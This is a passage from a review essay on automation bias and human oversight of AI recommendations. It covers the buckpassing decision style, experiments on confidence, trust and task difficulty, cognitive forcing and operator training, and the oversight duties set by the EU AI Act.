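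In the emergency, pilots tended to examine only the first airport on the list instead of comparing several. Under a strict reading of Janis and Mann's criteria, this would be poor decision-making. Airlines train pilots in a method much closer to vigilance, in which they gather facts, list options and weigh risks and benefits before they decide. One pilot said this can take hours when "you only have fuel for half an hour". If someone on board had a heart attack, most people would want the pilot to check the nearest airport for serious problems and then fly there, even though that decision is hurried.

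Pilots can do some of the careful thinking before an emergency begins. One version of the system highlighted possible problems at nearby airports during normal flight, then recommended airports once an emergency occurred. In the medical emergency, pilots with this version decided an average of 82 seconds sooner than those who received only recommendations, though with eight pilots in each group the difference was not statistically significant at the usual level. Several had already planned to use Casablanca and took the recommendation as confirmation. The preparation helped less when a pilot first had to spend several minutes on a failed engine, because the aircraft had moved by then.

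Each pilot flew alone, whereas airliners normally have two pilots. A second pilot might have thought of the traffic at Hanover or helped to check Casablanca faster.

### Choosing what to check

Vigilant people should make the best monitors when they have time to finish checking and the evidence can reveal a mistake. When alarms arrive too quickly, checking each one thoroughly can let more errors through. In an invented example, 40 alarms arrive in an hour, each with a recommendation, and four recommendations are wrong. A full check takes three minutes and catches 90% of errors, while a quick check takes a minute and a half and catches 60%. The system carries out any recommendation that nobody checks in time.

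| What the operator does | Alarms checked | Wrong recommendations among them | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checks in order of arrival | 20 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Quick checks of everything | 40 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Full checks of the 20 most doubtful | 20 | 3 | 2.7 |

The quick checker catches more errors than the operator who examines each alarm fully, even though each quick check is less reliable. The third operator does best, but only because she can tell which alarms are doubtful. Three of the four errors are among the 20 alarms she checks. If she chose alarms at random, she would catch 1.8 errors, the same as the first operator. An operator who knows one error would be far more dangerous than the others should check that alarm first, even if the machine is usually right about it.

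The MDMQ's vigilance scale measures whether people consider all the alternatives, but nothing in the MDMQ measures whether they know which ones to leave out when time is short. A high scorer might study the first 20 alarms and never reach the rest. Or she might adapt well, since according to conflict theory people are vigilant only when they believe they have enough time. Nobody appears to have compared high and low scorers on a monitoring task with both slow and fast periods.

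Such a comparison would also be a useful test of buckpassing. When alarms come too fast to check, nearly everyone has to accept some recommendations unexamined, so an operator who wants to avoid a decision will look much like her colleagues. She should be easier to identify after the rush, when she has time to review the recommendations she accepted but prefers not to.

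## Confidence, trust and task as predictors of reliance

An operator who doesn't review the recommendations she accepted, even when she has time, may be avoiding the decision. Or she may doubt her own judgement, think highly of AI, or have learned that this particular machine is hardly ever wrong. Researchers have tested these other explanations more often than buckpassing.

### Confidence in oneself and in the AI

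In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 American adults to plan four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment event. Before each one, participants rated their confidence in planning it themselves and in an AI's information about it. They could then click to see a plan from ChatGPT, and did so for 81% of the events.

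The odds of asking were about five times higher for each additional standard deviation of confidence in the AI, and about five times lower for each additional standard deviation of self-confidence. In the experiment by Mei and colleagues, the odds of looking at the AI's verdict were only about a fifth higher for each additional standard deviation of buckpassing. This comparison puts buckpassing at a disadvantage, because Colombatto and colleagues asked about the specific event that people were about to plan, whereas the MDMQ measures buckpassing in decisions generally.

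Confidence seemed to matter much less once people had asked for the AI's advice. Colombatto and colleagues scored how closely each plan resembled the AI's, from 0 to 1. An increase of one standard deviation in self-confidence lowered the score by 0.03, and the same increase in confidence in the AI raised it by 0.02. Monitors usually see the machine's advice without asking for it, so these small effects may predict their behaviour better than the large effects on whether people asked.

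Confidence in a specific answer may matter more. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), people made a decision, saw advice from an AI and could then change their decision. Each extra point of confidence in the first decision, on a scale from 0 to 100, made them 0.49 percentage points less likely to change it. Changing an answer more often when unsure can be sensible, since people who are unsure usually have more mistakes to correct.

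Colombatto and colleagues also tested whether people would notice an important step missing from ChatGPT's plans. Failing to notice is close to an omission error. Participants who asked for the AI's plan included the missing step 15% of the time, compared with 30% for those who planned alone. People who ask for help may be worse planners anyway, so a second experiment randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, and removed three steps from each plan. Those with advice included 18% of the missing steps and those without it 25%, so seeing the AI's plan made people miss more steps. More confident people included more of the missing steps, about 5 percentage points more for each standard deviation of confidence, whether or not they had received advice. The first experiment found no link between confidence and including the missing step, and the confident people in the second may have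 known more about planning events.

### Attitudes and personality

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 498 American adults four simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or finding another word for "enjoy", with a chatbot available for each. Afterwards, participants answered four questions about their attitude to AI and six about their need for cognition (how much a person enjoys demanding thought). A more favourable attitude predicted more use of the chatbot (coefficient 0.26), but need for cognition did not predict use (−0.07, p = .50).

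One of the attitude questions was whether people expected to use AI in the future, which is close to the behaviour itself. But answers to each of the other three questions also predicted use. The result for need for cognition is relevant to buckpassing because one of the six items is about liking responsibility for situations that require a lot of thought, and habitual buckpassers would presumably disagree with it. But finding another word for "enjoy" doesn't involve any responsibility that people would want to avoid.

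Need for cognition may have more to do with how people treat advice than with whether they ask for it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for a right or wrong answer. Those with a high need for cognition were best at resisting persuasion, though resisting is a mistake when the chatbot is right. Swaroop and colleagues found no significant link between need for cognition and over-reliance, but they cite an earlier experiment that did find one.

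Liking AI can make people easier to mislead. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes a study in which 295 people judged whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated, using guidance that supposedly came from either an AI or human experts. Among those given the AI guidance, people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling the faces apart, but there was no such difference among those given the human guidance. Both kinds of guidance were right only half the time, so following either could not help. With an accurate AI, the same attitude might have improved people's judgements.

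General traits have predicted reliance less well. Francis Xavier, Hughes and Korunka (2026), in *Mindfulness, creative self-efficacy, and communal-agentic orientation in human–AI decision-making*, studied 549 British professionals who set a budget, saw an AI's input and could then revise the budget. Neither mindfulness (paying attention to the present moment without judging it) nor creative self-efficacy (belief in one's ability to come up with creative ideas) predicted revision by itself, but the two interacted. Mindfulness tended to go with more revision among people low in creative self-efficacy and less among people high in it, though neither trend was significant. The interaction also lost significance in a larger model, so it needs replication.

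A personality trait can also relate differently to trust than to reliance. Swaroop and colleagues cite a review in which people who were more open to experience tended to trust AI more, but in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, more open people relied on the AI less. That result was only just significant (p = .035), and openness was one of five traits tested.

The effects in these experiments cannot be ranked from largest to smallest, because the researchers measured different behaviour.

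| Source | Predictor | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and colleagues | Confidence in oneself and in the AI | Asking for a plan, and resemblance to it |
| *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* | Confidence in the first decision | Changing the decision after advice |
| Yu and colleagues | Attitude to AI, need for cognition | Using a chatbot at least once on a task |
| Lancaster University | Attitude to AI | Telling real faces from fake ones |
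| Francis Xavier and colleagues | Mindfulness, creative self-efficacy | Changing a budget in either direction |

A person could score high on one of these measures and low on another. For example, someone might open a chatbot for every task but reject most of its answers, or change a budget in the opposite direction from the AI's advice. None of the measures in the table directly counts how often people gave up a correct judgement for a wrong answer from the machine.

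### Does low confidence explain buckpassing?

The correlation of −.68 between buckpassing and self-confidence in the Portuguese study is strong enough for low confidence to explain the whole link between buckpassing and the use of AI. If buckpassing is related to AI use only because of confidence, the correlations should multiply:

Buckpassing's correlation with AI use = −.68 × confidence's correlation with AI use

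The difference in looking that Mei and colleagues found corresponds to a correlation of about .1. A correlation of only −.15 between confidence and AI use would be enough to produce all of that difference, and this is easy to believe given how strongly confidence predicted asking for a plan.

Some evidence also goes against this explanation. The link between buckpassing and looking weakened by less than a quarter when Mei and colleagues adjusted for self-rated knowledge of nutrition and other characteristics. However, self-rated knowledge is not the same as confidence in each answer, so the adjustment may have missed part of the effect of confidence. Creative self-efficacy, which is also a kind of general confidence, did not predict whether people revised their budgets.

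To separate confidence from buckpassing, researchers could give people the MDMQ some days before a task, then record each first answer and the person's confidence in it before showing the advice. Using only the cases where the advice differed from the first answer, they could fit a model like this:

Log-odds of following the advice = *a* + *b* × buckpassing + *c* × confidence + *d* × buckpassing × confidence

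The model should also account for other differences between people and between cases. If confidence explains the link, buckpassing should no longer predict reliance among people who are equally confident. Cases where people are sure of their answers would be especially informative. An operator who defers because she doubts herself should stop deferring when she is sure that the pump is sound, but one who wants to escape responsibility may still hand over the decision, because she would be responsible for it however sure she was.

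Such a study would have to be large, because buckpassing and confidence overlap so much. If buckpassing had a standardised effect of .1 with confidence held constant, researchers would need roughly 1,450 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. They would also have to measure confidence before showing any advice. In the second experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, people who received advice reported more confidence in the AI afterwards, so later ratings would partly reflect the advice.

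Even a large survey could not show whether low confidence causes buckpassing or results from it. An experiment could raise some people's confidence with practice and good feedback, and tell others that a supervisor will answer for the result. Practice should bring high scorers on buckpassing closer to low scorers in how often they defer if they defer because of doubt, while being told about the supervisor should do so if they defer to escape responsibility. However, raising confidence may not change behaviour. Meyerhoff, Grinschgl and colleagues (2021) note in *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* that people who trust their memory less use more reminders, but that experiments that changed this trust did not always change reminder use.

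### Expertise

In theory, novices should gain more from AI than experts. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases, and its mistakes are unrelated to the user's. A novice who is right in 70% of cases will disagree with it in 34 cases out of 100, and the AI will be right in 27 of those. An expert who is right in 90% will disagree with it in 18, and the AI will be right in only nine. Following the AI every time would raise the novice's accuracy from 70% to 90% and leave the expert's unchanged.

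In a large 2024 study of radiologists in *Nature Medicine*, years of experience did not reliably predict who benefited from AI assistance. One possible reason is that experienced radiologists are not always more accurate. Another is that experience changes how people use advice as well as how much they need it. Swaroop and colleagues cite medical research in which less experienced experts trusted AI more.

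Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, interviewed 16 people who worked in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, or closely with people in those fields. Interviewees often put professional expertise ahead of AI recommendations, partly because they had information about a case that the model lacked. They also said they became more favourable to AI as they saw more of it. Such interviews help explain why experts choose to consult a tool, but they do not measure how often experts accept its mistakes.

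Subject knowledge and experience with an AI tool may have different effects. In the 2026 experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers resolved more silent defects than beginners, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. In the event-planning task, people who used AI more often in daily life copied more of its plan, though the correlation was only .16. An employer who counts years of working with a machine as expertise may therefore be measuring habit rather than skill at catching its mistakes.

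### Reliability and difficulty at sea

The machine and the task can change how much the same person relies on advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports two online experiments in which psychology students steered a simulated ship to avoid a collision. The students learned that the ship giving way should normally turn right and pass behind the other one. An automated aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and the students had eight seconds to pause the scenario and respond.

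In the first experiment, Caskade gave 72 students wrong advice on four of the 32 occasions that required a turn. When its advice was correct, students followed 82% of its recommendations to turn right and 61% of its recommendations to turn left. The same students used the same machine, so the 21-point gap came from the situation, most likely from whether the advice fitted the rule they had just learned.

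Students followed wrong advice 68% of the time and correct advice 72% of the time, which was not a significant difference. Pharmer and colleagues wanted students to follow Caskade more often, at a rate closer to its 87.5% reliability. But rejecting some of the advice helps only if students can tell which advice is wrong. With only left and right to choose from, a student who followed Caskade on a random 87.5% of occasions would turn the correct way 78% of the time, while one who always followed it would do so 87.5% of the time.

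In the second experiment, with 56 students, Caskade made more mistakes on harder problems, where turning left and turning right were almost equally safe.

| Difficulty | Occasions requiring a turn | Wrong recommendations | Share of advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 0 | 81% |
| Medium | 11 | 3 | 73% |
| High | 12 | 5 | 64% |

Pharmer and colleagues expected students to rely on Caskade more when the problem was hard, but the students relied on it less. Earlier studies summarised in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) also link harder tasks to more over-reliance. Pharmer and colleagues suggest that students noticed Caskade's errors on hard problems and lost trust in it, and perhaps overrated their own ability.

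The percentages may have a simpler explanation. They measure agreement with Caskade, not reliance on it, because the students did not choose a direction before seeing the advice. A student who ignored Caskade and turned the right way on 80% of the easy problems and 60% of the hard ones would agree with it on 80% of the easy problems, where it is always right. On the hard ones, where it is right seven times out of 12, she would agree with it only 52% of the time. Her agreement would fall by 28 points although she never relied on the advice. The experiment also made the advice less reliable as the problems became harder, so it cannot separate the effects of difficulty and reliability.

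A machine's reliability seems to affect how much people trust it more than how they use it. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens (2024), in which changes in reliability affected trust more than twice as much as they affected dependence. People who trusted automation more did not depend on it significantly more. In the ship experiments, however, trust and compliance correlated at .45 in the first experiment and at .59 and .67 in the two groups of the second. But students rated their trust at the end, when they already knew how often they had followed the advice and how well it had worked.

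### Transparency, feedback and the cost of checking

Telling people how a machine works might help them decide when to follow it. In the first ship experiment, the instructions explained that Caskade took the rule about turning right into account. Pharmer and colleagues compared the results with an earlier experiment, in which Caskade ignored that rule, and reported that compliance with correct advice to turn left had risen from 48% to 61%. But elsewhere the paper gives the earlier figure for left turns as 63%, which would mean that compliance had not risen. The paper also concludes in one place that the students steered more safely than those in the earlier experiment, and in another that they did not. Because both the instructions and Caskade's way of choosing a direction had changed, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the explanation.

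The second experiment tested transparency by showing a random half of the students Caskade's confidence in each recommendation. This made no significant difference to how often students followed the advice, how safely they steered or how much they trusted Caskade. But the confidence figures were not very informative. They were 65–69% on the hardest problems, where Caskade was right 58% of the time, and 75–80% on the easiest, where it was always right. A student who took them literally would have underestimated how much better the advice was on easy problems. A more accurate display might have helped, and a meta-analysis that Pharmer and colleagues cite found that transparency generally improves performance.

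The students also received a score after every turn, which gave them a chance to learn when Caskade was wrong. Jones and colleagues found that this kind of feedback strongly affects which chatbot people believe. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot with a record of being right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned which chatbot to believe. A plant operator who shuts down a pump on the machine's advice may never find out whether the pump would have failed, so she may adjust to the machine's reliability less well than students who see a score every minute.

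Wrong recommendations were also far more common in the ship experiments than they are likely to be in a well-run plant. When one recommendation in eight was wrong, students followed wrong advice almost as often as correct advice. When one in four was wrong, they followed 57% of the wrong advice and 75% of the correct advice. This fits the idea that people find rare errors harder to catch, but the second experiment also put all the errors on the harder problems.

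Neither experiment varied how much time or effort checking took. In a rough parallel from memory research, Meyerhoff and colleagues describe experiments in which people copied a pattern of coloured squares and could look back at the original whenever they liked. When each look took longer, people looked less often and relied more on memory. An operator who has to open three screens to see a gauge may likewise look at it less often.

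People may also overestimate how much time AI saves them. In a second study by Yu and colleagues, people expected AI to save them about 56 seconds on a simple task, but it saved only about eight. If operators make the same mistake, they may skip checks that would take only moments.

### Separating the person from the task

Suppose researchers give the same people several tasks and measure how often each person follows an AI that disagrees with them. Each score is then a sum:

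Reliance = overall average + person effect + task effect + interaction + noise

The person effect is how far someone's average across all the tasks lies above or below everyone else's. The task effect is how far a task's average across all the people lies above or below that of the other tasks. The interaction is whatever is particular to one person on one task. For example, a former ship's officer might trust her own judgment on tasks at sea but not on others. Noise is whatever would change if the same person repeated the same task.

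In this invented example, three people each do three tasks.

| | Pump alarms | Ship's course | Computer code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 85% | 45% | 50% | 60% |
| Ben | 60% | 55% | 35% | 50% |
| Cleo | 65% | 50% | 5% | 40% |
| Average | 70% | 50% | 30% | 50% |

Ana's person effect is +10 points, because she averages 60% and the overall average is 50%. The ship task has an effect of zero, so without other effects she would follow the AI on 60% of disagreements about the ship's course. She follows it on 45%, so interaction and noise together account for −15 points. A researcher would conclude that Ana relies on machines more than the others do after testing only pump alarms, but that she relies on them least after testing only the ship's course.

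In this table, differences between tasks account for 62% of the variation, differences between people for 16%, and interaction and noise for the remaining 22%. Interaction can be separated from noise only by repeating the tasks on another day. If Ana scored about 45% on the ship task again, the low score would be typical of her at that task, but if she scored 60%, it would have been noise. Noise can easily be this large, because a person who follows the AI half the time will typically score about 8 points too high or too low in a test with 40 disagreements.

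A questionnaire about someone's general decision style is best suited to predicting the person effect. But conflict theory suggests that buckpassers differ from other people mainly when a decision looks hopeless, which is an interaction between person and task. A fair test of buckpassing would therefore include both tasks that should bring out the style and tasks that should not.

Consistent behaviour within one session is weaker evidence of a trait than it seems, because what people have just done can affect what they choose next. In a third study, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned 592 people to use AI for two tasks or to work alone, then let everyone choose whether to use it for two more. Those who had just used AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone.

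### The same people on different tasks

Most of the evidence for consistency comes from people repeating one kind of task in one session, as in Swaroop and colleagues' logic puzzles. In the first event-planning experiment, 126 of the 200 participants asked for the AI's plan all four times and 16 never asked. If everyone had been equally likely to ask, fewer than one person in 200 would be expected never to ask. People clearly differed in how likely they were to ask, but all four tasks involved planning an event.

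The first study by Yu and colleagues used a wider range of tasks, including arithmetic, spelling, summaries and thank-you notes. Of the participants, 17.5% used the chatbot for all four of their tasks and 20.7% for none. If everyone had been equally likely to use it, about 5% would have used it every time and 8% never. Under a standard statistical model of such counts, the correlation between a person's choices on any two tasks is roughly .3. The carry-over from one task to the next may have raised this figure, and some people who opened the chatbot only wanted to double-check an answer. People also used AI more often for the harder versions of the tasks (57%) than for the easier ones (38%).

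*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) compared the same people's preferences among three AI advisors in two settings. When participants went from reading advice to choosing advisors for new tasks, their preferences shifted by 12.9 percentage points towards the advisor that best matched their values. This shift in the group's average does not show whether the people who most favoured an advisor in one setting also favoured it most in the other.

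The closest test of whether a habit carries over from one task to another concerned memory aids, not AI. Meyerhoff and colleagues gave 65 students two tasks on two consecutive days. In one, students dragged numbered circles off a screen in order and had to remember which ones belonged at a particular edge. They could move a circle near its edge in advance as a reminder. In the other, they copied a pattern of coloured squares and could look back at it more often to avoid memorising it.

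Students who used more reminders on the first day also used more on the second, and looking back at the pattern was similarly consistent. But students who used more reminders did not tend to look back more. Use of the aids on both tasks correlated with scores on a separate memory test, so the measures were not too noisy to show a correlation. With about 55 people in the main comparison, the study could have missed a correlation of .2, but it would probably have detected one much above .35.

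Each student therefore had stable habits, but they were specific to particular tasks. The chatbot users may have been more consistent because all of their tasks involved the same tool, so their opinion of it could influence every choice. Neither study measured how often people followed wrong advice, so the claims that some people over-rely on machines regardless of the task and that a buckpassing score could identify them are largely untested.

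## Choosing, training and supporting human monitors

An employer might still be tempted to use a buckpassing score when hiring monitors, most simply by rejecting the applicants who score highest.

### Rejecting high scorers

Imagine that buckpassing correlates at .1 with over-reliance, and that an employer rejects the highest-scoring quarter of applicants. If scores follow a bell curve, the remaining applicants average 0.42 standard deviations below the whole group on buckpassing. Their average over-reliance is therefore lower by:

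0.1 × 0.42 = 0.04 standard deviations

In an invented example, the applicants accept 30% of a machine's wrong recommendations on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The rule would lower the average among recruits to about 29%, so the typical recruit would accept 14.6 out of 50 wrong recommendations instead of 15. About 11 of every 25 people the employer rejected would have over-relied less than the average applicant.

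Even the correlation of .1 is a guess, because it is based on how often people looked at an AI's advice, not how often they followed wrong advice. If stressful work brought out buckpassing and raised the correlation to .3, the rule would lower over-reliance by 0.13 standard deviations, or 2.5 points in this example.

Applicants can also see what the questionnaire measures. Someone who wants the job is unlikely to mark "I avoid making decisions" as true, so the employer would mostly reject people who answer honestly. A cut-off score could be unfair too, because average scores differ by age and country for reasons that may be unrelated to monitoring. Given the averages in Mann's 1998 comparison of students, a cut-off that rejected 25% of the Western students would reject roughly 37% of the East Asian students.

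A better test would measure over-reliance itself. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) list testing candidates for susceptibility to bias as a common way to reduce it. An employer could give applicants a simulated shift in which some of the machine's recommendations are wrong. Applicants could not fake a good result, because they would have to find the errors, but they would probably be more alert than on an ordinary shift. No standard test of this kind exists yet, and Laux and Ruschemeier note that psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious bias predicts behaviour.

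Mei and colleagues see decision patterns as a guide to designing AI tools. An operator would have less reason to fake her answers if a high score led to a different display or extra training instead of rejection. But this only makes sense if the display or training works.

### Teaching people to decide carefully

Leon Mann helped create GOFER, a school course based on conflict theory. The name stands for its five steps, in which students clarify their goals, think of several options, gather facts, consider the effects of each option, and review their choice and how to carry it out. These steps closely resemble Janis and Mann's criteria for vigilance.

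Mann, Harmoni and colleagues (1988), in *Effectiveness of the GOFER course in decision making for high school students*, compared students who took the course with control groups. Twelve-year-olds who took it were more confident in themselves as decision-makers, reported better decision habits and knew more about decision strategies. Fifteen-year-olds also gained confidence and reported better habits.

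The researchers acknowledged that their evaluation fell short of an ideal test. One problem is that students described their own habits. UBC Sauder traces its questionnaire for teenagers to the same paper, and that questionnaire's "Cop Out" scale includes the item "I don't like to take responsibility for making decisions." Students who have just taken a course on making good decisions know which answer their teacher hopes for.

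The gain in confidence may matter more for buckpassing than the lessons in careful search, because buckpassing is closely related to low confidence and hardly related to vigilance. But no published study appears to have tested whether GOFER, or any similar course, makes people accept fewer of an AI's mistakes.

### Practising with a machine that fails

Employers can also let operators experience a machine's failures before they depend on it. Bahner and colleagues warned all their participants that the diagnostic aid could fail, but only half saw it fail in training, when it missed two of ten faults. The experimenter told that group which faults they had detected.

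Everyone then ran the simulated life-support system for 100 minutes. The aid reported the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the participants who had only heard a warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed faults in training. When the aid missed another fault later, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second missed it. The first group had learned about as much from one failure as the second had from training, but in a real plant the first fault the aid misses may wreck the generating unit.

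The groups were very small. The percentages for the first missed fault are consistent with 8 out of 10 people in one group and 2 out of 11 in the other, but the difference was still too large to put down to chance.

The training did not reduce commission errors, though. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of participants followed it. A fifth of those who followed it had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result. People who met wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they paid no more attention to the system when no alarm was sounding. Operators seem to learn to distrust only the part of a machine that they have seen fail, so their training should include both wrong diagnoses and missed alarms.

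The test came straight after the training, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and found that failures affected later behaviour more than correct advice did. But an operator may wait years for a real silent fault. If she meets one every six years, a monthly simulated fault would give her 72 chances to practise for each real one.

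*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Bahner and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since their training reduced one kind of error but did not eliminate it. The benefit may also be smaller with today's AI. Their aid was a conventional diagnostic program with a short list of possible faults, but nobody can show operators an example of every mistake a language model might make.

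### Making people think before they accept

"Cognitive forcing" interrupts people as they decide, rather than training them beforehand, to stop them from accepting the first plausible answer out of habit. Doctors do this with checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and rules that make them exclude an alternative.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied forcing designs to AI advice in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants saw photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used a forcing design, which made them answer first, click a button to request the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

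| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but left people far worse at questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. It did not significantly improve their results overall. The table suggests a reason. Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, the success rate on the other three quarters works out as:

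Advice shown immediately: (56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75 = 72%

Cognitive forcing: (57 − 0.25 × 27) ÷ 0.75 = 67%

Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. The loss may be due to chance, but if it is real, forcing improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, forcing is worthwhile only if each mistake it prevents is at least about 26 times as harmful as each one it causes. That could easily be true for a reactor alarm, but not for a meal plan.

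Swaroop and colleagues later found a similar pattern in an experiment with people solving puzzles under time pressure. Those who answered before seeing the advice over-relied on it less but were hardly more accurate.

People dislike being slowed down. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants who trusted a design more and wanted to keep using it tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A 30-second wait would also be hard to justify during an emergency, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and harm performance.

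The benefits may also depend on the person. Buçinca and colleagues report that cognitive forcing helped people with a high need for cognition more. When the AI was wrong, completely correct answers rose from 2% to 11% in this group, and from 3% to 6% among people with a low need for cognition. But both groups improved about equally at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group, so the evidence for a difference is mixed.

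### Who asks for advice?

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, but they could affect a vigilant person and a buckpasser differently. Advice on request should suit someone who likes to examine the evidence, form a view and then compare it with another opinion. This fits the experiment by Mei and colleagues, in which vigilant people spent longer reading.

Buckpassers asked for advice more often and read less, and a button that reveals the answer may relieve them of an uncomfortable decision. They could therefore get the most advice on the cases they least want to think about, even though the button is meant to make people think.

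Requiring operators to answer before they see the AI's recommendation stops them from passing the decision to it, but only if they answer sincerely. An operator who dreads deciding could click either option, wait for the recommendation and switch to it. A designer could look for this by checking whether an operator's first answers are unusually fast and no better than guesses. Having a supervisor review those answers gives the operator another reason to take them seriously, though accountability may also make the decision more stressful.

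No published experiment appears to have compared showing AI advice immediately, on request or after a first answer among people with known MDMQ scores. Such an experiment would need to assign people to these designs at random and test whether buckpassing predicts over-reliance more strongly with some designs than others.

### Advice without a verdict

Another approach is to give operators evidence instead of a recommendation to accept. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes "evaluative AI", which provides evidence for and against each option a person is considering. For a failing pump, the display might show that the vibration readings support a shutdown while the temperature readings count against it.

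Miller recommends this approach for decisions that are fairly rare, have medium or high stakes, and leave people time to explore. He also warns against suppressing intuition, because experts often use it to find good options quickly. He argues for the approach in his paper but does not test it.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, tested something similar on 140 people, who sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. After people gave their own answer, the AI recommended a category, analysed all three without choosing one, or played devil's advocate by arguing against the person's answer, even when it agreed with it. One version of the AI was 90% accurate and another 65%, while people working alone were right about 80% of the time.

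With the more accurate AI, recommendations led to the highest final accuracy. When that AI was right, people who received an analysis or counter-arguments instead of a recommendation ended up wrong more often. With the less accurate AI, both alternatives reduced over-reliance compared with recommendations. The analysis also led to the highest accuracy, but only its advantage over counter-arguments was significant.

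These results suggest withholding the AI's verdict when the AI is worse than the person and giving it when the AI is better. But Ma and colleagues counted any wrong final answer as over-reliance if the AI was also wrong, so the measure includes people's own mistakes. The more accurate AI was wrong on only two of the 20 items, which makes its over-reliance figures especially unreliable. The analysis was also not entirely neutral, because it highlighted the two categories the AI ranked as most likely.

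A display without a verdict takes away a buckpasser's easiest way to hand over the decision, so she may look for a supervisor or delay instead. A devil's advocate could be worse for her, because it adds reasons to doubt her choice without offering a better one. In an emergency, looking for a supervisor or delaying could do more harm than following a machine that is usually right.

### What European law requires

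*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the system's output.

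The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Doctors, for example, would find it hard to use that authority if their hospital penalised them for overriding software.

These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in one annex of the Act, such as safety components in electricity supply, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products listed in another, such as medical devices. For aviation, the regulation requires the European Commission to take the requirements into account when it writes its own rules for the sector.

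Some monitoring tools may fall outside the requirements. The same regulation narrows the definition of "safety component" to exclude systems that their providers intend solely for purposes such as assisting users or improving efficiency. A program that recommends when to service a pump might be excluded, even if operators come to depend on it for safety. The regulation also weakens a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and now requires organisations only to take measures to support that understanding.

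Detailed standards should eventually explain how companies can comply. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. The others were still in development.

### Whether awareness is enough

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider who only warns that people tend to over-rely on machines would miss the purpose of Article 14, which requires oversight to be effective. They also point out that the provider can't control much of the problem. The employer's decisions affect how many screens an operator watches, how tired she is and whether she has time to check.

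The experiments support their doubts about notices. Bahner and colleagues warned everyone that the machine could fail, yet most of the people who had only heard the warning missed the first silent fault. Article 14, however, is about the human tendency to over-rely. Skitka's training about automation bias was closer to that, and it reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Even then, students followed more than two in five of the wrong directives. Awareness can therefore help people question a recommendation, but there is little sign that it helps them notice a failure when no recommendation appears.

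Monitors can also make mistakes by distrusting the machine too much. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that, because Article 14 mentions only over-reliance, providers may encourage users to reject the machine's advice too often, for instance by attaching doubts to every output. The extra mistakes would then harm the employer and the people affected by the decisions.

The law requires more than awareness of over-reliance when an AI system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. At least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. Two people who cannot see each other's answers have less opportunity to leave the checking to each other. In Skitka's study, pairs who shared one display made no fewer errors than people working alone.

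Proving that automation bias caused a particular accident would be difficult, since one wrong decision could have many causes. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could review the working conditions and the times recorded for each decision. They describe experiments on each oversight arrangement as a possible "gold standard", but expect regulators to find them too expensive to require everywhere.

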